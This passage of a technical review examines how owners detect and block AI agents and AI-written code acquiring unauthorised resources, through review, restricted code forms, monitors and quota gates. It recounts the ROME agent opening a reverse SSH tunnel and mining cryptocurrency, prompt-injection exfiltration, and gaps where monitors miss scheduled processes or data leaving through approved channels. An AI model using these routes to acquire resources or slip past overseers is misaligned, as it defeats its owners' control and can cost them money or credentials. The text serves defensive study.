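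The evidence on how the size of a change affects detection is weaker. Braz and colleagues used one change of one length, so their results cannot show how detection falls as the code grows. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 code changes that AI agents proposed on GitHub. It found that maintainers' rejections of security-related changes were more strongly associated with complexity and wordiness than with explicit security topics. But maintainers can reject a change without finding a flaw in it, so these rejections do not measure detection.

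More worryingly, they found that the median review took 3.92 hours for security-related changes and 0.11 hours, under seven minutes, for the rest. Maintainers also merged a smaller share of the security-related changes (61.5% against 77.3%). The researchers identified security-related changes by searching titles and descriptions for keywords and checking the matches by hand, so a change titled "Speed up monthly report" would probably count among the rest, even if it rented a machine. One agent, OpenAI Codex, wrote about two-thirds of the changes, so the short median may partly reflect how people use that product.

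### The case for replacing human review

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that coding agents have made mandatory human review unnecessary. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and agents now produce code faster than people can read it. In Monperrus's view, a person who reviews an agent's code under that pressure approves whatever looks right and passes its tests, so the review provides little more than the appearance of assurance. Monperrus proposes having an independent agent review every change and calling in a person when the agent is uncertain or the change crosses a stated risk threshold.

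The human experiments give this some support, since a reviewer who finds 3% of password leaks is a weak safeguard. But the paper presents no new experiment, and much of its evidence concerns how well agents fix reported bugs. An agent that can fix a known bug may still approve a component that works correctly but also keeps a credential.

Monperrus considers several objections to using models as code reviewers. A model may approve a change without reporting its uncertainty, which a human reviewer would usually admit. If the same family of models writes and reviews the code, both may overlook the same flaw. An attacker can also put text in a change that instructs the reviewing agent to approve it, and Monperrus concedes that no defence fully solves this. Monperrus proposes using reviewers built on different models, requiring them all to agree before approval, and training models to report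 uncertainty.

The whole scheme depends on the last remedy, since people see only what the agents pass on to them. Yang and colleagues' results are discouraging here, because their detectors often identified the harmful step but downplayed it. Xiong and Zhang also conclude that neither a single scanner nor a majority vote can replace checked human judgement, and they recommend sending unclear or consequential cases to people. In practice this is fairly close to the position of Monperrus, who keeps human approval for high-risk changes. An owner can define a request for new machines, credentials or lasting processes as high-risk. Such a rule should depend on what the component obtains, not on whether the reviewing agent is uncertain.

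### When a second reviewer helps

Two reviewers can work together in two ways. If either one's alarm is enough to stop a component, the pair misses only what both miss, but it collects the false alarms of both. If both must raise an alarm, most false alarms disappear and the misses add up. Take two reviewers who each miss 10% of harmful components and flag 2% of harmless ones, with errors that have nothing to do with each other:

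| Rule | Harmful components missed | Harmless components flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 10% | 2% |
| Either alarm is enough | 1% | About 4% |
| Both must raise an alarm | 19% | 0.04% |

If both reviewers overlook exactly the same components, the second row's 1% goes back to 10%, and the second reviewer has achieved nothing.

Real tools fall somewhere in between. In the npm study, IntelGuard missed 6.2% of the malware and GuardDog missed 10.1%. If their errors had been unrelated, the two together would have missed 0.6%, but they missed 2.6%, about four times as much. IntelGuard did slightly better overall when paired with MalPacDetector, a classifier that missed 26% on its own. That pair missed 2.8% but raised fewer false alarms, and it had the best overall score of any pair the researchers tested.

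Guo and colleagues found that the strongest tools performed worse, on average, when paired with another tool so that an alarm from either was enough to flag a package. Combining two versions of SAP that use the same 140 features brought no improvement, because both missed almost the same packages. Adding Packj to GuardDog caught several hundred more malicious packages, but it also added about 6,000 false alarms and lowered precision from 97% to 50%.

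One proposal for saving money is to screen every package with GuardDog, which takes 2.55 seconds per package, and send only the flagged ones to a language model. A package is then reported only if both tools flag it. When GuardDog and IntelGuard had to agree, recall was 86.3%, about 7.5 points lower than when IntelGuard ran on every package.

Combining tools from different fields did not reliably separate malicious skills from benign ones. *MalSkillBench* paired scanners for software packages with defences against malicious prompts, so that one would check the code and the other the instructions. Some pairs caught every malicious skill but also flagged every benign one. Others, when both tools had to agree, raised no false alarms but found at most 5% of the malicious skills. Neither kind of tool checks whether a skill's instructions and code fit its advertised task, so combining their verdicts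 does not check this either.

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 skills and found that 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. They take this as evidence that each scanner covers a different kind of risk. They may be right, but Xiong and Zhang warn that low overlap does not establish this. Three scanners that each raise their own false alarms would disagree just as much. An owner has to check a sample of the disputed skills to find out whether the scanners are catching different risks or raising different false alarms.

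The same arithmetic applies to a person and an AI reviewer. If the AI misses 7% of harmful components and a person who knows what to look for misses half, together they miss 3.5%, provided their misses are unrelated and the person reads everything. A person who reads only what the AI flagged can rule out false alarms but cannot find the harmful components it missed. In Xiong and Zhang's pool, about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged should have been flagged.

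An AI reviewer can list everything a component could obtain, and a fixed rule or a person can then compare that list with the grant. This way, the AI can't dismiss what it has found. The owner can also have someone read a random sample of the components that passed. If the reader finds no overreach in 300 of them, the rate of overreach that the reader can find is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Human readers miss things too, so the true rate could be perhaps twice that.

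## Restricting generated code so that review can be complete

Every detector misses something, but an owner who has an AI system write code can also restrict the form that code takes and accept only components whose resource use a tool can determine before they run. The admission theorem showed that a gatekeeper can keep out all unsafe programs if it may also refuse some safe ones. A public registry could hardly impose such a rule on millions of existing packages by independent developers, but an AI system can rewrite a component that is refused.

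This table lists six restrictions, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Restriction | What the check settles before the run | What the owner must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted imports and calls | The text uses no library or function outside the list | The checker, the language's runtime and every library on the list |
| No dynamic evaluation or computed commands | The program cannot turn text into new code or commands | The same, and the checker's coverage of the language |
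| Manifest checked against the code | The code can have no effect that the manifest leaves out | The analyser and its descriptions of library functions |
| Capability passing | The code can use only the objects it receives | The compiler, the runtime and the library that supplies the objects |
| WebAssembly with permitted imports | The module can call only the outside functions it lists | The WebAssembly runtime, the functions behind the list and the program that checks it |
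| Proof-carrying code | The program obeys a stated rule on every input | The proof checker and the tool that states what needs proving |

### Permitted imports and calls

*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about medicines by writing small Python programs. These may import only four standard modules, for arithmetic, statistics, text patterns and JSON data. A checker parses each program and rejects it if it contains any other import or a `while` loop, which might never end. Under these rules, a report builder could add up last month's sales but could not import a library that contains `request_machine()`.

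Each library on such a list needs its own review. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) permits 24 Python modules, including the numerical library NumPy, and has to ban NumPy's file functions separately. Its checker examines imports in the program's text and again when the program loads them. The rules assume that violations are accidental, which fits an overeager agent but not an attacker. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* acknowledges that a hostile program could in principle use a Python object it has received to get into the program running it, so the system adds a separate sandbox.

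A list of permitted names also does little if the program can run text as code, so both checkers ban `eval` and similar functions. *MoMHa* (2026) usually bans them too, but permits `eval` for mathematical tasks, where programs use it to work out formulas. An owner could avoid that exception by supplying a function that only does arithmetic. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the model receives a specific error message when the system rejects such a call, and can correct the code on its next turn.

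The amount of legitimate code the ban excludes depends on the language. In *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors*, McCann (2026) argues that a strict check would reject most ordinary Elixir programs because common Elixir idioms rely on dynamic features. McCann gives no measurements, but the low share of traceable `eval` and `exec` calls in the npm survey described earlier also suggests that a strict check would reject much legitimate code.

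### Manifests checked against the code

A manifest lists the resources that a component may use. For the report builder, it might name one database to read and one file to write. Pandey and colleagues note that developers of phone apps and browser extensions usually request more permissions than they need, while developers of agent skills more often declare too few. Phones and browsers enforce their permissions, so an app that declares too little stops working, but a skill that does so still works. Signing the manifest does not solve this. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) points out that a signature identifies the signer but does not tie the skill's behaviour to what the manifest declares.

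In a companion paper, Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, sets out how to check a skill's scripts against its manifest:

1. An analyser works out every effect that each script could have, such as reading a certain folder or contacting a certain host. It relies on a table that describes what each library function does.
2. If a script uses `eval` or reflection, the analyser records "any effect", which exceeds every manifest. It does the same when a script starts another program, unless that program belongs to the skill and the analyser has examined it too.
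3. The checker refuses the skill if any effect is missing from the manifest.
4. The agent's runtime repeats the analysis each time it starts, so it does not have to trust the author's results.

Metere's example is a skill that fetches and summarises web pages. The analysis finds that the skill's script also writes to a cache not listed in the manifest, so the author has to declare the cache or change the script.

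Checking scripts does not cover actions that a model chooses after reading a skill's instructions. Metere therefore has the runtime reject any tool call that needs a kind of access the manifest does not list. If the capacity sentence in SKILL.md led a model to order a machine, the runtime would refuse the order.

By default, the published software searches scripts for text patterns, but the proof assumes an analyser that never misses an effect, so a skill that passes this check has not met the proof's conditions. *SkillGuard* (2026) relies more on enforcement while the skill runs, with a manifest modelled on Android's. It has a separate permission for creating background processes, which it classes as dangerous.

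### Handing the program what it may use

In a capability-passing design, a program can affect the outside world only through objects that its owner has given it. Each object, called a capability, identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a system of this kind for code that agents write in Scala. The compiler tracks which capabilities each part of a program can use, and TACIT runs only code that compiles.

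Suppose the owner supplies a database and an output file, and the AI system writes this simplified program:

```
def build(sales: Database, report: File) =
  report.write(chart(sales.read()))
  request_machine()
```

The compiler accepts the line that writes the chart, because it uses only the two objects supplied. It then finds no function named `request_machine` and rejects the whole program. It would still reject the call if the function existed in an ordinary library. Agent code can use a shared function only if the function's author wrote it under the same restrictions or a programmer has vouched for it. TACIT also bans reflection and unchecked type conversions, which could let code bypass the tracking.

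The owner can lend an object for part of a program. If the report builder received a `machine` object for one block of code, the compiler would reject any code that stored the object for use after that block. This keeps a program from holding access for too long, although access ends at a point in the code rather than after a set time. TACIT checks some other limits only while the program runs, such as whether a file is inside the permitted folder.

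These restrictions did little to reduce the models' performance in tests. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote Scala than when they called tools in the usual way. Between 0.32% and 7.93% of their code snippets needed another attempt. On 300 software repair tasks, one model solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five tasks. The shared library is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each customer-service interface needed a few hundred more.

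Odersky and colleagues also tested whether agents would leak secret files. Two models leaked nothing in 131 trials each when TACIT protected the files, compared with 2 and 11 leaks when it did not. The tests did not include requests for machines, but the file protection depends on the same tracking of objects. The Scala feature that tracks them is still experimental, so an owner has to trust a fairly new part of the compiler.

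### WebAssembly modules with declared imports

WebAssembly is a program format that compilers for many languages can produce. A WebAssembly program, or module, starts with no access to files, the network or other programs. It lists its imports, the outside functions it can call, and the runtime rejects a module that refers to any outside function missing from that list.

Suppose the AI system compiles a report builder that still contains the extra call:

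```
imports:    read_sales, write_report, request_machine
permitted:  read_sales, write_report
```

McCann's system checks a module before every run. It verifies a signature that ties the module to a certificate, then reads the imports from the module itself and compares them with the permitted list. Here it finds `request_machine` and refuses to load the module. If the AI system removed the name from the imports but left the call, the module would be invalid. Building the name during the run by joining "request_" to "machine" wouldn't work either, because WebAssembly has no instruction that finds a function by its name.

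This check examines only the contents of the module's list and requires no understanding of the rest of the program, so Rice's theorem does not apply. McCann measured 39 to 42 microseconds per check on four components.

The result is only as precise as the functions on the list. McCann's list includes functions that let a module describe a web request or a command for a separate program to carry out. A module that imports one of them could describe an order for a machine, and the separate program would have to reject it. The system in *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) gives every module a single import that handles all outside calls, so harmless and harmful programs have the same import list, and the host has to check each call as it arrives. Narrow functions such as `read_sales` let a reviewer determine more about a module before it runs.

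McCann estimates that the design requires trust in five components that people can audit, instead of about 37 modules with some 17,000 lines. The supporting proofs are on paper, and no proof checker has verified them. Memory errors can also occur inside a module, as *WADE* (2026) explains, and an attacker could exploit one to misuse the functions the module already has. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes three preview versions of the standard interfaces that give WebAssembly programs access to files and networks, and considers them not yet fully mature. McCann's system excludes these interfaces altogether.

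### Programs that come with a proof

With proof-carrying code, the producer supplies a proof that the program obeys a rule, and the consumer checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. The consumer therefore need not trust the producer or the tool that found the proof.

Linux's eBPF programs show why this is useful. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a safe program that writes two pieces of data into an 800-byte space. The second piece can start anywhere from byte 0 to byte 800, and its maximum length is whatever space remains, so it never goes past byte 800. The kernel's verifier tracks the ranges for the starting position and length separately, adds them, and rejects the program because the total indicates that the data could reach byte 1,600. The same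 imprecision caused an interval analysis to flag a report builder with equal numbers of regions and workers. A 33-step proof shows that the eBPF program stays within the 800 bytes.

*bpf* (Sun, 2025), a proposed set of changes to the Linux kernel, supplies such proofs. When the verifier cannot establish that a step is safe, the kernel sends the exact question to a solver outside the kernel and checks the proof that comes back. With these proofs, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 previously rejected programs. The largest proofs were 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked them in about three seconds. The checker has about 5,000 lines of code, compared with more than 500,000 for a solver.

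Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in this small checker, including failures to check some proof steps, and showed that a forged proof could make the kernel accept an unsafe program. Their replacement, Keel, was 1.3 times as fast as the original and comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs. Its users still have to trust the C compiler and the verifier that generates the statements to be proved.

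Without such proofs, developers have to rewrite safe programs until the verifier accepts them. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 such changes and confirmed that the original program was safe in every case. One project had to split its code into seven programs. Unhelpful error messages add to the work. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) explains that the final message identifies the operation where checking stopped, but the cause is earlier in the program.

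AI systems can increasingly write the proofs. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), Claude Code wrote about 6,000 lines of proof for one step of a compiler, with high-level guidance from researchers. *P³* (2026) recommends planning a program and its proof together, because an awkward program structure can make the proof much harder to find. An AI system can easily do this for a new component, but doing it for an old package would mean starting again.

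Deleting `request_machine()` from the report builder is simpler than proving that the program never reaches it. A proof makes more sense for a service that is allowed to rent up to ten machines, because its owner cannot delete the call and needs to know that the service never holds more than ten.

### Permission flags in Deno and Node.js

Node.js and Deno, a similar platform, can limit what a program may access without restricting how its author writes it. An owner might start the report builder like this:

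```
deno run --allow-read=./sales --allow-write=./reports report.js
```

The program can read one folder and write to another. It cannot contact a cloud provider, even if it builds the request from pieces as it runs, because Deno checks permissions when the program tries to connect rather than by scanning its code. A reviewer can learn this from one line without reading `report.js`.

Deno's documentation describes several limits on this protection. All code on the same thread has the same permissions, so a charting package gets every permission the report builder has. A program allowed to start other programs or load native libraries can do things outside Deno's control. Deno advises treating either permission as full access, and recommends further isolation, such as a virtual machine, for untrusted code.

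Node.js offers a weaker guarantee. Its *Permissions* documentation calls the system a "seat belt" that stops trusted code from using resources by accident, and states that malicious code can bypass it. Node.js' *Wednesday, July 29, 2026 Security Releases* (2026) fixed a fault that could give a program access to files outside its permitted folders, and two others that let diagnostic features write outside them. An earlier fix, listed in OpenJS Foundation's *OpenJS Security Update Q1 26* (2026), closed a gap involving local connections between programs. Node.js also has an audit mode that reports forbidden actions without blocking them, which can help an owner draft a manifest.

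Researchers have tried to give each package its own permissions. *Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System* (2021) did this by changing Node.js. *NodeShield* (2025) argues that modified versions of Node.js take a lot of work to maintain, which discourages adoption, and it enforces its limits without changing Node.js.

### When an agent needs a shell and the network

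Many useful agents need open network access and a shell. These restrictions either forbid both or lose much of their value when the owner allows them. Existing skills would also be hard to convert. Besides the widespread shell access described earlier, Pandey and colleagues found signs of network access in 31% of the skills they examined. These signs show what a skill may be able to do, and some skills could probably work with less access.

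However, the agent and the component it writes can have different permissions. While developing the report builder, the agent may need a shell to install tools, run tests and investigate errors. It can do this on an isolated machine without cloud credentials. The finished report builder runs every month and only needs to read sales and write a report, so the owner can require a restricted form for it. McCann's design allows restricted and unrestricted components in the same system, though only the restricted ones get the full guarantee.

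An owner can sometimes replace the shell with a few specific commands. TACIT supports this, but Odersky and colleagues warn that outside programs escape the compiler's checks, so the protection depends on which commands are allowed. They advise adding a sandbox. Their software repair test kept shell operations available, so the small loss they measured does not show how much an agent would lose without a shell.

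These restrictions are usually acceptable for components that do a known job repeatedly, such as building reports, converting files or calculating prices. Such components need few outside functions, and the owner can reuse the permitted list for similar jobs. More refusals are also worth accepting for a component that handles powerful credentials, since a single mistake there could do serious damage. The restrictions are a poor trade for installers, build tools and debugging sessions, where the next command often depends on the result of the last one. The owner has to run those in isolation, with network filtering and quotas to limit what they can obtain.

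## What runtime monitoring adds and where it stops

A program can rent a machine only if a cloud provider accepts its request. Other kinds of acquisition also need a grantor, a system that supplies the resource. An operating system starts a lasting process, a credential store releases a key, and a payment service moves money. The report builder might call `request_machine()` in plain text, join the name from two halves, wait for month-end, or leave the decision to a model that reads SKILL.md. The cloud provider receives the same request each time, so refusing it blocks the rental whichever pathway the code uses, and nobody has to understand the code.

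A grantor can apply only the limits the owner has set, so the owner has to give the report builder its own identity, limited to one machine, instead of the company's general cloud token.

An owner can monitor the report builder at several layers, and can either record what happens at each or block it:

| Layer | What a record shows | What blocks an acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| System calls | Files it opened, programs it started | A kernel rule that refuses the call |
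| Network traffic leaving the machine | Addresses it contacted, and when | A filter that allows only the sales database |
| Process lifetime | A worker still running at minute 61 | Destroying the machine at minute 60 |
| Credentials | Which keys it requested | Issuing only a read-only database key that expires after an hour |
| Spending and quotas | A second machine on the account | A quota of one machine |

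An analyst can spend days studying a record of a request, but by then the component already has the resource. Blocking the request prevents the acquisition, but it needs a rule that software can apply as the request arrives, and a mistaken block stops legitimate work. The same technology often supports both recording and blocking. *ClawLess* (2026) attaches small programs to the Linux kernel for tasks ranging from tracing system calls to filtering network packets, and an owner can change the policy without rebuilding the kernel.

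### System calls and network traffic

A system call is a program's request to the operating system's kernel, such as to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. *Pack-A-Mal* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that runs a package in a sandbox and extracts the commands, files, domains and network addresses from its system calls. For the report builder, the list would include the sales database and, if the program ordered a second machine, the cloud provider's address.

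The list does not show why the program did any of this. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that a system-level monitor cannot distinguish an agent writing a data analysis script from a compromised agent writing a malicious one. Encryption makes this worse for network filters. If the report builder also stores its reports with the cloud provider, a connection to that provider could be an upload or an order for a machine. A filter that checks only the address has to allow both or block both, but the provider can tell them apart.

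AgentSight tries to recover the purpose of an agent's actions by reading the agent's exchange with its model before encryption and linking it to kernel events. It links them by checking which process started which, whether an event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the model's reply, and whether the same filename, address or command appears in both. Another language model then analyzes the linked record. In one test, an agent building a C project followed hidden text on a web page and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the actions as not fitting the task. This was a single attack staged by the researchers. The second model also analyzes the record separately from the agent's run, so AgentSight can report such a theft but does not prevent it.

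A monitor can also miss events in processes it doesn't follow. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a kernel monitor attaches to one process by its number, so the monitor used in the paper had to be extended to child processes and containers. Without that extension, the record for the report builder would leave out the activity of a cloud command-line tool that the builder started as a separate program.

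### Processes that outlive the job

Following child processes does not catch everything an agent leaves behind. Suppose the agent that wrote the report builder also adds an entry to the machine's scheduler to run a script every hour. The scheduler starts the script after the agent exits, so the script is not a descendant of the agent, and the delay is far longer than half a second. AgentSight would not connect the script to the agent.

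Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, address this by attaching labels to files and network connections:

1. When the agent sends its model a new prompt, the kernel monitor gives that exchange a number.
2. Any file the agent then writes receives the number as a label.
3. A process that later opens or runs the file takes on the label, even if an unrelated program started it.
4. Network connections from that process carry the label too, so an analyst can trace them back to the original prompt.

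Bao and colleagues tested the labels on a scheduled job that opened a remote-control connection long after the agent had installed it, and the labels led back to the exchange that produced the script. They also traced a command in one session to an instruction that an earlier session had written into AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for agents. These two cases are the only evidence so far that the labels are accurate. The researchers have not measured how often the labels miss a link or spread to processes unrelated to the agent.

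For the report builder, destroying the machine when the hour ends is simpler and also removes the scheduler entry. But anything the component has set up elsewhere keeps running, such as a second rented machine or a workflow it added to a shared repository.

### Credentials, quotas and spending limits

The most reliable way to limit credentials is not to issue them. The report builder needs only one key, which reads the sales database, and the issuer can make it expire when the job ends. But this control fails if the job can find other keys on the machine. The OpenAI agents that searched for exposed credentials did not have to ask an issuer for them. Before the job starts, someone has to clear old tokens from the machine's files and environment variables, or run the job on a fresh machine with none on it. It may also help to leave a few fake keys on the machine. No legitimate job has a reason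 to use a fake key, so any attempt to use one is good evidence of overreach.

A quota limits how much of a resource an account can hold, so a quota of one machine blocks a request for a second. A spending cap is looser. If the granted machine costs $1 an hour and the owner sets a cap of $5, the component could rent four more machines for an hour without exceeding it. The cap is still worth having for purchases that no quota covers. A budget alert is weaker than either, because it only notifies someone after the money is spent.

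### Which rules a gate can enforce

Quotas and caps belong to a class of rules that software can enforce exactly. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out which rules are in this class when the software is a gate that allows or blocks each of an agent's proposed tool calls before it takes effect. Ray requires the gate to stop every sequence of calls that breaks the rule and never to interfere with one that obeys it.

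Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory is sufficient to recognise whether the calls so far are acceptable. The result adapts the enforcement classes of Hamlen and colleagues to actions that nobody can undo, such as payments. For a cap, the gate has to remember only a running total. If the component has used *u* units and asks for *v* more under a cap of *c*, the gate allows the request when

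*u* + *v* ≤ *c*

The report builder is allowed one machine and has already used it, so the gate blocks a request for another, which would bring the total to two. The rule "send nothing after the user withdraws access" is just as easy to enforce, because the gate only needs to record whether the user has withdrawn access.

No gate of this kind can enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed". If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate cannot take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have confirmed it. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would enforce the rule, but the gate cannot delay actions.

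Other rules depend on meaning. Ray gives the example of a rule that an assistant must never email personal data to an unapproved recipient. Software can check the recipient against a list, but a judge, usually a language model, has to decide whether the text contains personal data. The judge will make mistakes. For a given rate of missed violations, the information it reads sets a minimum rate of false blocks, and combining several judges that read the same information can't lower that minimum. "Use a second machine only if the report really needs it" also depends on meaning in this way, while "use one machine" does not.

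Owners may also want to check their rules before relying on them. Ray shows that if a rule language has two counters that can go down as well as up, no algorithm can always determine whether a set of rules would ever block anything. An algorithm can do so for a restricted language whose counters only rise, which is enough to express caps, quotas and revocation. An owner who wants rules that a tool can analyse might therefore limit total machine-hours, which only increase, as well as the number of machines in use at once.

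The gate can only count events it receives. When an agent runs the report builder, the tool call is probably something like `node report.js`, and the request for a machine happens inside that program. A gate on tool calls would allow the command without counting the request. Requests should be counted at the cloud provider, which receives them.

### How a firewall exposed the ROME agent

The best-known case in which monitoring revealed resource acquisition involved an Alibaba team building ROME, an open-source agent model. According to *Let It Flow*, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the team's training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to probe or reach the internal network, and others were for traffic resembling cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as a conventional security incident, such as a misconfigured outbound filter or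 a break-in.

But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own system records and with traces from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training in which the agent used tools and ran code. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular training episodes. The team found in the logs for those episodes that the agent had started the tool calls and code that led to the traffic.

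In one episode, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Such a tunnel lets someone at the other end reach the machine. A filter on incoming connections does not stop it, because the connection starts from the inside. The agent also mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors that the team had allocated to other work. Nobody had prompted the agent to open a tunnel or mine, and its tasks required neither.

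The tunnel clearly counts as an acquisition of network access. The mining is harder to classify because the processors were already running for the team. If the agent had permission to use them, the mining used them for an unauthorised purpose, and only the coins would count as an acquisition.

The first warning came from the firewall rather than the training curves that researchers normally watch. This is good evidence for keeping a record outside the system being trained. It is not evidence that static review fails, because the paper mentions no attempt to review the agent's commands before they ran. A reviewer might well have rejected a plain command to open a tunnel to an unknown address, and a stricter outbound filter would probably have blocked the tunnel too. The team's sandbox software can give each sandbox its own network policy, but the paper does not say whether one was in force.

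People still dispute what happened. A reply to sfv in *sfv's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, suggests the agent may have installed a malicious package. The commenter argues that a reverse tunnel would be nearly useless to an agent already working inside Alibaba Cloud but very useful to an outside attacker. Matching timestamps cannot rule this out, since a package the agent installed during an episode would also send its traffic then. The detailed tool-call logs should be enough to settle it.

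Another LessWrong discussion, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, quotes a follow-up message that a commenter attributes to Alibaba. According to the message, the model's task was to investigate abnormal processor use, and it simulated a miner to create a suspicious process, all inside an isolated sandbox with no outside effects. That account is hard to reconcile with firewall alerts and a tunnel to an external address. The message may describe a different episode, and the paper is the better source because the message reached the discussion second-hand. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the researchers tightened the model's restrictions afterwards and that neither they nor Alibaba immediately responded to questions.

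A filter on outgoing traffic would block the tunnel whether the agent or a malicious package opened it, so the dispute matters mainly to whoever has to fix the cause.

### One minute in a sandbox

Owners can also monitor a component in a trial run before they approve it. *Do Not Mention This to the User*, the survey that confirmed 157 malicious agent skills, combined pattern scanning, trial runs and human review:

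| Stage | Skills | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from two public registries | 98,380 | |
| Flagged by static analysis | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Showed at least one runtime indicator | 762 | 17.8% |
| Confirmed as malicious by two reviewers | 157 | 20.6% |

The researchers ran each flagged skill in an isolated container with 2 GB of memory, a 60-second limit and a set of fake keys. They invoked it three to five times with different inputs, some written by a language model, and recorded system calls, file access and network traffic. Runtime indicators included a fake key leaving the container, a connection to an undocumented domain, and an unexpected attempt to gain administrator rights. Most of the 605 non-malicious skills that showed an indicator were legitimate tools, such as credential managers and security testing programs.

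The trial runs reduced the reviewers' work by more than four-fifths. About one in 27 static flags led to a confirmed case, compared with one in five runtime indicators.

The paper also compares the precision of a static scanner, at most 1.1%, with that of the combined method, 99.6%. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of running the code. The 1.1% applies to a whole registry, where malicious skills are rare, while the 99.6% comes from a test set of 300 skills, half of them malicious. The researchers drew the malicious half from the 157 skills that their own method had already confirmed. They drew the benign half from skills with no static flags, which are the easiest to clear. The paper also reports an average of 0.6 false alarms per batch of 60 test skills, which would put precision nearer 98%.

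The trial runs probably missed a lot. The researchers read by hand a sample of 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills they had not confirmed. They found dormant triggers in 93.2%, meaning conditions the 60-second run had not met. Another 4.9% were legitimate security tools, and 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session to work.

In an appendix, the paper calls the 93.2% "dormant malware". This conflicts with its 1.1% precision figure for static scanning, which counts every unconfirmed skill as harmless. If the whole group were malware, there would be about 3,850 more malicious skills, and the precision could be far higher. But a condition that isn't met within a minute is not malicious in itself. A safer conclusion is that some of the relevant code never ran in most of the skills the trial run failed to confirm.

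Two of the confirmed skills show how much the monitoring window matters. A skill for editing presentations opened a remote-control connection every 30 seconds, so a one-minute run had a good chance of recording it, but the default run in Pack-A-Mal lasts 10 seconds. Another skill downloaded its harmful part only if it had administrator rights and was running on a machine with a production name outside office hours. A test container is unlikely to meet all three conditions.

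Extending the monitoring window has limited benefit. Running each of the 4,287 candidates for an hour would take 4,287 machine-hours and still miss most month-end triggers, as would repeated runs on the same day. The 94,093 skills that static analysis did not flag were not run in trials in the main survey, so monitoring could not catch what the scanner missed.

### Permitted channels and late alerts

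Monitoring against a grant cannot detect misuse that stays within it. *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) reports a warning from China's cybersecurity agency, CNCERT, that malicious skills can trick users into running crypto-mining software. Like the stranger's training job described earlier, mining on the report builder's own machine for the granted hour breaks neither the machine quota nor the process limit. A service that rents its tenth permitted machine for no good reason also breaks neither limit.

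Such misuse can still leave traces. Alibaba's firewall flagged traffic typical of mining, and a strict outbound filter would stop a miner from reaching its servers. A computation that needs no outside connection until it delivers its result is harder to spot. If the result goes out in the sales report, through a channel the owner has approved, a monitor that checks only where data goes and how much is sent will record nothing unusual.

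An alert can also come too late. When Vu and colleagues demonstrated their sandbox on a malicious package that steals private keys, it recorded the theft, but the keys still reached the server standing in for the attacker's. A sandbox with real credentials and an open network connection can therefore cause the harm it was meant to detect. The survey of skills avoided this by using only fake keys and not forwarding outgoing traffic. That makes the test safe, but a skill that has to download its harmful part may then do nothing harmful during the test.

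A fast alert may be good enough for resources that the owner can take back. If the owner shuts down a second machine after ten minutes, the loss is ten minutes' rent. A copied key is harder to deal with because the owner has to replace it everywhere and check what someone may have opened with the copy in the meantime. It makes sense to block requests for credentials and payments, and to rely on alerts only where the loss is small and reversible.

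### What monitoring and blocking cost

Recording adds fairly little running time. Zheng and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.9% when Claude Code worked on three software tasks with AgentSight running. Bao and colleagues' labels slowed similar tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. One team ran each task only three times and the other only five, and some of the differences are about a second, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The figures also leave out the time people spend reading alerts.

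Blocking costs more when it depends on a fallible judge. Ray tested gates on a small local agent in 949 episodes per condition, with judges of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters:

| | No gate | 3-billion judge | 7-billion judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Calls that the gate stopped | None | 78% | 12% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks by stopping nearly four calls in five, and the agent completed about 30% fewer tasks. The larger one interfered much less, but its reduction in attacks could be due to chance. Both judges are small models with particular settings, so better judges might offer a much better tradeoff between preventing attacks and completing tasks.

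Blocking also changed what the agent did next. When Ray repeated 389 tasks with and without the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. After a refusal, an agent may stop or try another route, and owners cannot tell which from a record of its behaviour without a gate. They therefore have to test it with the gate switched on. For the report builder, that means refusing the second machine in a trial and checking whether the agent reports the problem or looks for another token.
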